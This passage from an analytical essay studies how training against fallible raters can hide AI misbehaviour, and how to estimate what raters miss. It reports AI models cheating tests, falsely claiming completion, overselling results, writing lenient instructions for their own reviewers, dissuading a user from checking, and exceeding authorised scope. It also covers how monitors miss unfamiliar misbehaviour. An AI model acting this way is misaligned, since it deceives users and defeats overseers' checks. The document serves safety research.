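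A judge may be weak on all work or only on certain kinds. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On one external benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were approvals of failed work. The errors clustered in applications where success is hard to verify and in tasks with many steps. For tasks longer than 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failures they approved rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, so they couldn't confirm that an agent had done everything a long task required.

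This supports the pessimists' expectation that missed faults are concentrated in work that is hard to check. It doesn't show what training would do, because the judges scored a fixed set of attempts and no agent was trained on their verdicts. A judge might catch some of these failures if it saw more of the record.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's language before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses received the highest rating. In a test about products for sale, all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured became more common. On political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by about 4.1%. Satisfaction and misleading language therefore rose together, but the study did not measure the evaluators' accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of them ended up believing something false.

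Training with lie detectors can make a model either honest or evasive, as the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates, so adding an automatic check doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

### Good behaviour in chat, misbehaviour elsewhere

In all these experiments, the rater examined the faulty work and approved it. Training can also leave misbehaviour in kinds of work that no rater examines. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

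Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not directly rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and attempting sabotage.

The team then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. A developer who relied on the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

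The safety training did not include the kind of work in which the sabotage occurred. This was the problem, since raters have no special difficulty in recognising sabotage. In the earlier formula for detectability, q, the chance that a rater looks in the right place, was zero for those tasks. More varied safety training reduced the misalignment, so developers can correct this failure if they know which kinds of work they have left out.

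The result is also a reason not to assume that g is large. Good behaviour learned in chats did not reliably carry over to agentic work, although Anthropic's later training against biased reasoning did improve results on a held-out test. How far an improvement spreads probably depends on how much the new task resembles the old ones. The experiment gives little evidence about how often the same problem would arise by itself, because the team taught the model about ways to cheat.

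### Experiments in which every mistake counts the same

None of these experiments varies the stakes while keeping the difficulty of checking the same. Kenton and colleagues count all wrong answers to mathematics problems equally, and Wen and colleagues treat a program that fails one test the same as a program that fails all of them. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied more serious misbehaviour, but agentic tasks differ from chats in many ways besides the damage a model can do.

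Their results therefore measure how many mistakes raters miss, not how much harm those mistakes would do. Raters with similar catch rates can miss mistakes that do very different amounts of harm, as in the earlier example of rare but very harmful cases.

Harm can even fall while the approval rate rises. Suppose that in each set of 100 wrong programs, ten would do 50 units of harm each and the other 90 would do 1 unit each. If the 30 programs that evaluators approved before training included all ten serious ones, they would do 520 units of harm. If the 48 approved after training included no serious ones, they would do 48 units. There is no sign of this in the published results, but they don't rule it out.

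The experiments also keep the amount of checking constant, whereas outside the laboratory people often check important work more closely. Closer checking might expose the serious faults, or the model might have learned to produce faults that are hard to find even then. To find out, experimenters would have to vary the stakes and the amount of checking separately.

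## What reports on the models of 2025 and 2026 show

Evidence about commercial models comes mostly from users and from tests that developers publish. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a detailed user's account in his April 2026 essay, which describes how Opus 4.5 left a conversion to asynchronous code unfinished. He draws mainly on his work with that model and its successor, Opus 4.6.

Greenblatt writes that both models oversell what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they often cheat without clearly saying so. This behavior occurs mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks that a program can't easily check. His impression is that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing the work.

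### What Greenblatt saw

After Opus 4.5 admitted that it had not done the conversion, Greenblatt told it to remove the old functions and make everything use the new ones. It did only part of this and again finished without mentioning the rest. He thinks one reason was that the existing tests called the old functions. Training may have penalised the model both for failing tests and for changing them, which is a common way to cheat. Moving the tests to the new functions would also have made any fault in the new code easier to see. If he is right, sensible penalties for visible misbehaviour helped to produce work that looked complete when part of it had not been done.

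In another case, Greenblatt had several runs working in parallel to raise the same score. He then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One approach scored much better because of blatant cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the model's summary, but the model didn't point it out, and Greenblatt wasted time having it merge and tune the approaches. When he asked about cheating, the model confirmed it immediately.

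He often has a second AI review the work, which helps in fairly simple cases. But when a working model launches its own reviewer, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a more lenient review. Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them what kind to look for, and misleading write-ups have occasionally persuaded even reviewers who were looking for the right kind. A run that cheats and exaggerates may get a better review than an honest run that accomplished more.

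Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project somewhat less accurately when the system running it had already used periodic reviews to decide what to work on, even though the later reviews followed a somewhat different process. This looks like an effect of Goodhart's law that arose without any further training, as the system repeatedly changed the project in response to reviews.

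To stop Opus 4.5 from finishing early, Greenblatt gave it a checklist and blocked it from exiting until it wrote a statement that it had completed the task and every item on the list. The model sometimes wrote this statement when it was false. Greenblatt calls the statement clearly a lie, although he says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent. Perhaps the model had learned to treat the required words as a way to exit rather than as a claim somebody would believe, but a transcript isn't enough to tell.

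Opus 4.6 left far fewer jobs badly incomplete. Greenblatt attributes most of this to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), because the trouble tends to start late in a long job. But he saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6. When building a software exploit, for example, it can be reasonable to simulate some parts while working on others, but models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a full success. On some sets of tasks, he saw it cheat well over half the time.

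Around the time Greenblatt switched models, he also began giving them more of the tasks that seem to encourage cheating, which are very hard and have no clean automatic score. We therefore can't tell from his experience whether the model or the work led to fewer visible gaps and more hidden cheating. The change would look like displacement if both models had done the same work.

### How far one user's experience carries

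Greenblatt says his use of AI is unusual because he often leaves groups of agents running unsupervised for a long time on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects these problems to be less common when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary code. Some people have told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less but is also less competent on loosely specified work.

Many of his examples may also reflect poor ability. Given a hard task with complicated constraints, a model will often relax the constraints, sometimes without saying so, and solve a version of the problem that is of no use to anyone. It may not have understood why the constraints mattered, and it may also have learned in training that it could get away with not checking.

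Some readers of Redwood Research's essay described similar trouble. One wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed, almost always without checking, that the test had already been failing. Another, who runs a software security company, said that when a model found no real flaw, it tended to report something anyway, such as a missing login on a service that was never meant to have one. Greenblatt's experience is therefore not unique, but these comments can't establish how common it is, because readers who had no trouble had less reason to write in.

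His hardest-to-check tasks also tend to be long, difficult and loosely specified. A model may misbehave on them because nobody checked such work properly in training, because they are beyond its abilities, or because a long job gives it more chances to go wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare tasks that are equally hard for the model but differ in how easily people can check them.

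Greenblatt was surprised by how much his experience differed from Anthropic's system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. From the cards, he would have expected the models to behave very well, and Leike's audits had also rated Opus 4.5 highly. His unusual tasks probably explain part of the gap. He also suspects that Anthropic has fitted its models too closely to its own measurements, and that commercial incentives or other biases may lead the company to understate problems.

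Comparisons between models can also mislead if misbehaviour is concentrated near the limit of a model's abilities. A more capable model will then look better on a fixed set of tasks simply because they are easier for it, and the misbehaviour may return when users give it harder work. A fairer comparison would use harder tasks for the more capable model.

Greenblatt's predictions account for this, because they concern tasks that are as hard for future models as his current tasks are for current ones. He gives about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will have virtually disappeared by then. However, he thinks similar misbehaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can check the answer, and checking the work may be nearly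 as hard as doing it.

The prediction of improvement has some early support. One reader reported that Opus 4.7, released within days of the essay, was better at finishing whole jobs. The same reader had heard about new rules meant to prevent some of these behaviours from a company that makes training tasks for Anthropic, at least a month before the essay appeared. Optimists expect correction to work this way, with users noticing half-finished work, complaining about it, and giving the developer a commercial reason to fix it.

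The prediction of persistence is harder to test because it applies to tasks where experts may disagree about whether the model did well. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought the main problem might become flagrant cheating that people could easily detect afterwards. By April 2026, he thought the more likely problem was work that looks good but is poor, in fields where people struggle to judge it.

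### Habits or schemes

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to the essay on LessWrong. He accepted that current models behave as Greenblatt describes, and said the essay had convinced him that the behaviour was more common than he had thought. In a later edit, he said he had probably underestimated its importance too.

But Marks draws a different conclusion about the danger, because he thinks the behaviour comes from learned rules of thumb. The models have good habits for work that was easy to grade in training, make only a superficial effort on other work, and describe their results too favourably. They don't appear to be following a plan to deceive anyone. Marks thinks this makes the behaviour easier to detect and measure, and less likely to do harm beyond making the models less useful for certain tasks.

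Marks lists several worse kinds of misbehaviour that people might have expected from models this capable. He says they mostly don't seek power across many situations, secretly undermine their training or safety tests, or strategically cover up their mistakes. They also generally don't try to influence the world beyond the task at hand, for example by steering money towards causes they favour. He thinks people should count the absence of such behaviour as good news, just as they count each new failure as bad news.

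The disagreement is therefore about the kind of misbehaviour that remains. A habit of skimping on unchecked work can be widespread without being directed against anyone. A model that was deliberately hiding its actions would try to make them hard to detect, and might try hardest when the stakes were high. In the earlier formula, habits could leave the covariance between harm and detectability near zero or even positive, while strategic concealment would lower it.

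However, Marks doesn't consider current models aligned enough to automate alignment research, and he thinks the worse kinds of misbehaviour could appear in more capable models. His main worry about the present kind of misbehaviour is that developers may fail to make AI good at hard-to-judge work before they need to rely on it.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He had not seen Opus 4.5 or 4.6 seriously try to cover anything up, but he had seen them do things that made their mistakes less visible, and he suspected this was partly intentional. He was less confident about very rare cases. He also thought some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly consistently about how a grader would score them.

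He saw the absence of scheming as weaker evidence than Marks did, because he had never expected much scheming from models at this level. Looking back, he estimated that in 2024 he would have given about a 2% chance that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would be a schemer. But given how much current models cheat, he was somewhat surprised that they do not cover it up more often and that they usually admit it when asked.

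Boaz Barak agreed with Marks, and argued that research on scheming should focus on making sure that people would find out if it began. Someone who replied to Barak doubted that they would. He guessed that if models were scheming by the time AI could fully automate AI research, there was only a 50% chance of finding evidence he would consider conclusive.

### The early versions of Mythos Preview

One reader questioned whether the models were as open about their mistakes as Marks claimed, pointing to examples involving Mythos Preview in the system card for Opus 4.7. In one, the model had never started part of its job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay progress.

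Talking a user out of checking is more worrying than leaving a problem out of a summary, because it lowers q, the chance that anybody looks in the right place. Even obvious evidence may then go unseen. Asking the model about the delay did not produce an honest answer here either.

Marks acknowledged that early versions of Mythos Preview had in rare cases taken active steps to conceal mistakes. He called one example terrifying to read in a system card. But he believes the final version no longer does this. He was very sceptical that it had instead learned to conceal mistakes more effectively.

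The reader objected that nothing in Opus 4.7's system card implied that Mythos Preview had stopped. The reply was that the card's examples came from varying snapshots, not necessarily from the final model. That weakens the reader's evidence against the final model but doesn't establish that the model is honest.

Marks also suggested a possible cause, which is that the model may have practiced avoiding a fallible, error-seeking overseer during training. If so, the pessimists' mechanism operated in a major commercial model, but Marks wanted to see whether later models behaved the same way. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents involved no concealment, which fits Marks's view, but four cases are too few to rule out rare concealment.

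### Rates on impossible tasks

Some developers test honesty by giving a model a programming task that nobody can complete honestly. Any claim of success is false, so the testers have a ground truth without having to judge the quality of the work.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results. Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, a figure All Things How also reports in its summary of Anthropic's system card. According to that summary, the rate fell to 12.5% when the instructions told the model not to cheat. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. This figure appears in OpenAI's system card for the model and comes from tests by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception by AI. The figures for Mythos Preview below come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on that model's system card.

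| Model | What testers counted | Default rate | Rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to cheat | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Attempts to cheat | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attempts to cheat | 45% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | False claims of completion | 10% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | False claims of completion | 7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | False claims of completion | 29% | – |

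The Claude and GPT figures are not comparable because they come from different tests and count different things. Small differences among the Claude models may also mean little. All six Claude rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model and instruction. If so, chance alone would typically move a rate near 45% by about 8 percentage points. The difference between 45% and 37.5% could then easily be due to chance, but the fall from 37.5% to 12.5% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 probably isn't.

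Greenblatt described the 20% rate for Mythos Preview as similar to that of earlier models, and found it alarming because Anthropic was presumably trying to lower it. But the rate is about half that of Opus 4.6 under the same kind of instruction.

Opus 4.7 usually doesn't cheat when told not to, so it must often be able to recognise cheating. By default, though, it cheats in nearly half of attempts. Inability alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, which fits Marks's picture of a habit that a plain instruction can often override. But whoever writes the instruction has to anticipate the problem. Greenblatt likewise found that explicit rules about what counted as cheating often prevented the worst cases, but not softer exaggeration.

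Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks using a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 had a cheating rate of 24% with a neutral prompt and 31.6% when instructed not to cheat. The same instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%.

The tasks in these tests are impossible, so honest work has no chance of earning full marks, as it would on an ordinary task. A model can only cheat or admit failure. If one job in 50 were impossible in this way, a 29% rate on those jobs would mean false claims in about 0.6% of all jobs. Bowkis and colleagues cite the two rates as evidence that such behaviour gets worse on harder tasks, but the rates don't show this by themselves, because neither comes with a rate for easier tasks.

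### GPT-5.5 at work inside OpenAI

Apollo Research found the apparent jump in dishonesty, from 7% to 29% in one generation, in only one test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests of covert action, which includes misrepresenting or withholding important information. However, the model showed at least moderate signs of recognising that it was in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. It may have behaved better in some tests because it recognised them.

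OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking on ordinary work. It took records of internal coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had both models continue from the same point, with a simulator supplying the responses of outside tools. When another model was asked to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones, it picked the real one 52.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

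An automatic monitor then rated each continuation for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, but nearly all the misbehaviour was of low severity. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

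How reassuring these results are depends on what the monitor recognises. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as level 3, the monitor gave a 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to test how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour. In that test, 95% of the level 3 cases still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3.

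The drop matters because OpenAI's staff mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. The monitor might therefore flag a serious but unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour without any person seeing it. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pass unusual lower-rated cases to reviewers. Optimists can point out that the monitor noticed nearly all of these cases, though pessimists can reply that this does little good if they look too minor for anyone to read.

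OpenAI's test of factual accuracy has a similar bias towards known problems. It uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, so it probably underrepresents subjects on which users don't notice errors. On this test, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

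Later models don't show a steady improvement. In separate tests of agentic coding, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI caught this misbehaviour and acted on it before the public could use the model.

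Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more favourable, reporting no new concerning alignment properties. This general statement is useful evidence about the behaviours Anthropic tested, but it gives no rate to compare with the earlier ones.

### When experts judge the work

Expert review is a more direct way to test whether work only looks good. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR compared it with automatic tests. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the tests in 38% of cases, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use. It needed better tests of its own, better formatting and other improvements.

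Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The comparison still shows how much an automatic test can miss, even in programming, where checking is supposed to be easy. But an experienced programmer could find the flaws by reading the code, so a developer could catch more of them by paying for that review during training.

Kirgis and co-authors set a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished AI research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the papers rejected the results for both. A further run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

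This fits the idea that models do better on parts of a job that a computer can check, such as getting code to run, than on parts that require judgement. It also shows that suitable experts can sometimes recognise poor research. However, the original authors had already spent a long time on the same questions, unlike most reviewers and certainly unlike the raters used in training. The authors might also have been harder on approaches that differed from their own.

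Neither comparison establishes that the models misbehaved, because a weak researcher can make an honest effort and still produce a paper that experts reject.

### What the failures cost

Greenblatt's observations and the two expert comparisons all suggest that automatic checks overstate the quality of a model's work, and that this is a practical problem on difficult jobs. They don't measure how the overstatement changes as work becomes harder to check. The developers' rates don't either, since testers can easily judge an impossible task with a known answer.

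There is even less evidence about harm. Most of the failures Greenblatt describes wasted his time. In one case, a script for setting up new computers produced errors, but the model reported only that the job was done. He found the problem quickly, when he tried to use the machines, and could fix it. He thinks the behaviour currently sets back safety research only modestly more than it sets back work on making AI more capable. He fears much greater harm from future models, including a loss of human control.

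As with the GPT-4o update, this evidence includes only failures that somebody noticed. Marks's claim that the present behaviour mainly makes models less useful has the same weakness, because it rests on harms that people have traced to a model.

OpenAI's severity ratings come closest to measuring harm, but their 0 to 4 scale doesn't show how much worse one level is than another. Suppose 1% of a million continuations contained minor misbehaviour and each did 1 unit of harm, for a total of 10,000. At the reported rate of 0.01%, there would also be 100 cases at level 3. If each of those did 10 units of harm, they would add only 1,000, but at 1,000 units each they would add 100,000, which would be most of the harm.

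## How to estimate the misbehaviour that raters miss

When a rater approves a faulty program, the rating looks the same as it would for a sound one, so a developer needs other evidence to estimate how much misbehaviour raters miss. That evidence can come from better judges, faults that the developer planted, tasks with known answers, later events, or the model's own account of what it did. All of these sources can miss faults too, and they are least useful when they miss the same faults as the raters.

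### Regrading by better judges

The most direct method is to have experts review, without a time limit, a random sample of outputs that raters have already scored. Detectability is roughly the share of the faults the experts find that the raters had also noticed. If the experts record how much damage each fault could do, the same sample can be used to estimate the covariance between harm and detectability. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators regraded work that an automatic proxy had scored, but they had only minutes for each item.

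The sample has to include approved outputs, because that is where the missed faults are. Suppose 10 of every 100 outputs are bad, and raters reject six of those along with two good ones. The 92 approved outputs then include four bad ones, or about 4.3%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a general formula, which it applies to answers released without review:

error rate among approved outputs = π · (1 − R) / (1 − b)

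Here π is the share of all outputs that are bad, R is the share of bad outputs that raters reject, and b is the share of all outputs that they reject. If a new model makes half as many bad outputs and R stays the same, the share of approved outputs that are bad falls by about half. A fall in that share is therefore not evidence that raters catch a larger share of the bad outputs.

Experts are expensive, so a developer may have them check a few hundred verdicts by a judge model and let the judge grade the rest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the correction for the judge's mistakes:

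share of outputs that are good = (q − α) / (s − α)

The judge approves a share q of all outputs, a share s of the good ones and a share α of the bad ones. If q = 0.82, s = 0.95 and α = 0.30, then 80% of outputs are good and 20% are bad.

Now suppose training makes the bad outputs more convincing but no rarer, and the judge starts to approve half of them. Its overall approval rate rises to 86%. A developer who still uses the old value of α will calculate that bad outputs have fallen from 20% to 14%, although the true rate is still 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise warns that reported improvements may reflect a judge's errors. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so developers can't in general carry them over from one agent to another. Experts would have to check a fresh sample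 after each substantial round of training.

### Two reviewers and their overlap

Experts miss faults as well, and there is an old method for estimating how many. To count the animals in a wood, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many animals in a second catch have marks. Two reviewers who read the same work separately can estimate the number of faults in a similar way:

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

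Suppose one reviewer finds n₁ = 40 faults, the other finds n₂ = 30, and m = 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, there are 60 in total. Together the reviewers found 50, so they missed about 10. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992.

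The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose training has also left 50 faults that show none of the signs both reviewers rely on. Neither reviewer finds any of these, so the counts are still 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate is still 60. The true total is 110, so the reviewers have missed 60 faults, rather than the 10 that the estimate implies.

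A less extreme overlap in blind spots causes a smaller error. If d₁ and d₂ are the two reviewers' chances of noticing a given fault, and there are many faults, the estimate will be close to

N / (1 + Cov(d₁, d₂) / (E[d₁] · E[d₂]))

where N is now the true number. The covariance is positive when both reviewers find the same faults hard, which makes the estimate too low. It is negative when they specialise in different faults, which makes the estimate too high.

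El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated thousands of inspections of a document with 30 faults. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy fault and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The table gives the median estimates from those simulations. Its average numbers of faults found and missed are calculated from the chances above.

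| Hard faults among the 30 | Found by at least one inspector | Estimated total | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 29 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 18 |

The number of missed faults rises from 2 to 18, but the estimate stays at about 1. Training against the signs that raters look for shifts the mix towards hard faults in the same way, even if it creates no new ones. The method would then be most misleading for the models trained hardest against their raters.

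The method can still be useful for simpler decisions. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that a variant of it did better than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. An estimate can be quite inaccurate and still correctly indicate whether a second inspection is worthwhile.

Tests on real documents also produced low estimates. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used software professionals' inspections of NASA requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known faults. No version of the method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, estimates from one of the better versions were typically 27% too low. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

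*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also reports underestimates, which became more accurate with a correction based on experience. Such a correction might help with AI outputs if developers had enough past cases with a known number of faults. It would be unreliable after training, for the same reason that an old estimate of a judge's error rate would be.

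Using AI models as the two reviewers could make the overlap worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialised decision model had been confidently wrong. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated its error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. The wording of the grading criterion may have pointed clearly to one answer, which all the judges followed. If so, a second set of criteria might help more than another judge.

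### Planting faults of known severity

A developer can estimate how many faults raters miss by planting a known number of them. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972. To study harm, a developer could plant faults at several levels of severity in otherwise sound work, mix that work into the raters' ordinary queue, and record how many faults the raters notice at each level. Serious faults are rare in natural samples, but a developer can plant as many as the raters have time to read.

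The invented results below come from raters who notice fewer of the more harmful faults.

| Harm of each fault | Share of planted faults noticed | Share of natural faults at this level before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 9% |
| 100 | 40% | 1% |

With these figures, average harm is 2.8, average detectability is 0.778, and the covariance is about −0.52. The raters would notice 78% of natural faults but only 59% of the harm. If the developer ignored the last column, planted equal numbers of faults at each level and averaged the results, the two percentages would be 60% and 42%. Planting faults shows how well raters detect each kind, but the developer needs another source, such as regrading, to learn how common each kind is.

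Planted faults may also be easier to notice than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument that the method is inaccurate for software because planted faults are much easier to find. Suppose raters notice 80% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones. If they find 40 natural faults, the developer will estimate that there are 50 in total when there are 100.

One remedy is to plant real faults. Before the inspections in the NASA study, researchers put back mistakes that the documents' authors had made or that had come to light later in development. An AI developer could do the same with faults that experts had found in a model's approved work. These would be harder to spot than average because they had already got past the raters, so the developer should mix in some that the raters had caught. The collection would still leave out faults that the experts also missed.

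A model could also produce the faults. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another team tries to find them with agents' help. The teams would catalogue the type and severity of the errors the second team missed. This would test reviewers on more inventive faults than people might think of. However, a model that hides errors on request may do it differently from one that has learned in training to leave out whatever nobody checks.

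### Tasks where somebody knows the answer

The other two stand-ins that Bowkis and colleagues propose both use a model's own mistakes. One uses tasks that specialists can judge easily but other people cannot. A developer could train a model on non-specialists' ratings, then have specialists grade the results. The faults that the non-specialists missed would have arisen naturally, and the training could have shaped them.

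The other stand-in uses research finished after the model's training data ends. The developer could give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from partway through a real project, have it continue the project, and compare its work with what the human researchers did and found. More finished projects are available for testing older models because their training data ends earlier.

An agent with internet access might look up the published result, so the developer would have to block or monitor its searches. Finished projects are also not typical of research, and people may have finished them because the question had a clear answer. A published answer can be wrong, too.

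Both approaches require someone who knows better than the raters. The pessimists worry most about work that no living expert can judge, and results from easier tasks may not apply there. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when developers train a model on easier tasks, they can't directly measure how well its skills carry over to tasks they can't evaluate. Estimates of how much misbehaviour raters miss have the same problem. If raters' catch rates fell steadily as their disadvantage grew, developers would have reason to expect even lower rates beyond the range they had tested, but they couldn't check how much lower.

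### Waiting for outcomes

Developers can use delayed checking to measure missed faults as well as to supply a reward. They can compare the raters' original verdicts on a model's forecasts, designs or business advice with what happened later. People must be able to observe the result and trace it back to the model's work, but they don't need a better judge than the original raters.

How well it works depends on the field. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where researchers can readily test most hypotheses and tend to find errors, with psychology, where they find errors less reliably.

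The greatest weakness is in estimating the covariance. Developers can wait for outcomes only where they can tolerate failure, so their data will contain few of the most harmful cases. In the earlier example, 99% of cases did 1 unit of harm and 1% did 1,000. If a developer waited for outcomes only in the ordinary cases, every fault in the data would do the same amount of harm, and the measured covariance would be zero whatever the raters missed elsewhere. If detectability in the ordinary cases were 0.95, the developer would conclude that training had removed 95% of the harm, even if it had removed only 18%.

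### Asking the model to confess

A model may know about shortcuts that no reviewer has spotted. Greenblatt often got a straight answer just by asking about them, and OpenAI has tried to train models to give such answers reliably. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a report, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer when a system message asks for one. In the report, the model:

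- lists the instructions and aims, stated or implied, that its answer should have met
- assesses whether the answer met each of them
- notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating. This avoids the problem of raters penalising a model for each admission. OpenAI can use this scoring on ordinary training tasks because nobody needs to know whether the model really misbehaved.

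OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all test cases. The share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI says that the model was very likely to confess when it had misbehaved.

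The most encouraging result came from an experiment in which OpenAI asked the model to write texts with an exact number of words in each sentence. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool this judge by writing false word counts after its sentences, but its confessions became more honest during training, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

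*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the reward for the task with the reward for the confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But if the model admits the trick, it can point to the evidence, and the judge only has to check one specific claim. An honest confession earns more than a denial as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

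Barak and colleagues add that more blatant and deliberate misbehaviour should be easier to prove in a confession. This would help the optimists if blatant misbehaviour were also the most harmful, but an agent can do great damage by quietly skipping a safety check and may then have little evidence to offer in a confession.

OpenAI found that most of the missing confessions came from the model not realising that it had done anything wrong. Innocent mistakes matter less to this dispute, because a model that honestly tries to avoid bad behaviour makes them too. The harder case is a model that has learned not to check the parts of its work that nobody sees. It may not know that those parts are wrong, and so have nothing to confess, even though its failure to check came from training.

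A follow-up analysis of a newer training run found that confessions became more explicit about bad behaviour on most tests. They seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Many of the confessions that seemed worse were borderline cases, where the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring too high. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

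In the LessWrong discussion of the post by Barak and colleagues, one critic gave an example in which a model gets more reward for being dishonest. Suppose the model has subtly tampered with a measurement. If it confesses only to some minor faults, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the omission. If it explains the tampering, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession down. With a reward of 1 for an accepted confession and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.999 for concealing the tampering and 0.95 for explaining it.

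The critic suggested a bonus for the worst fault the model accurately confesses. In this example, a bonus of just over 5% of the normal reward would make honesty the better choice. If the judge had only a 20% chance of understanding the explanation, the bonus would need to be about four times the normal reward. The OpenAI team replied that it was exploring heavy penalties for confessions that left out any tampering, and judges with more computing time than the model they judged.

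The same critic worried that models would learn to report what a person would have reported from the easily visible signs. Such a model would confess to the faults that raters notice and say that everything else was fine. A developer who compared its confessions with the raters' verdicts would see a large overlap and wrongly conclude that the raters had missed little, as can happen when two reviewers share a blind spot.

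Methods other than confession training can also get franker answers from models. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested several on models that state things they believe to be false. The best methods included further training on general examples of avoiding deception, and prompts that encourage honesty. Like confessions, these methods can't reveal faults that the model doesn't know about.

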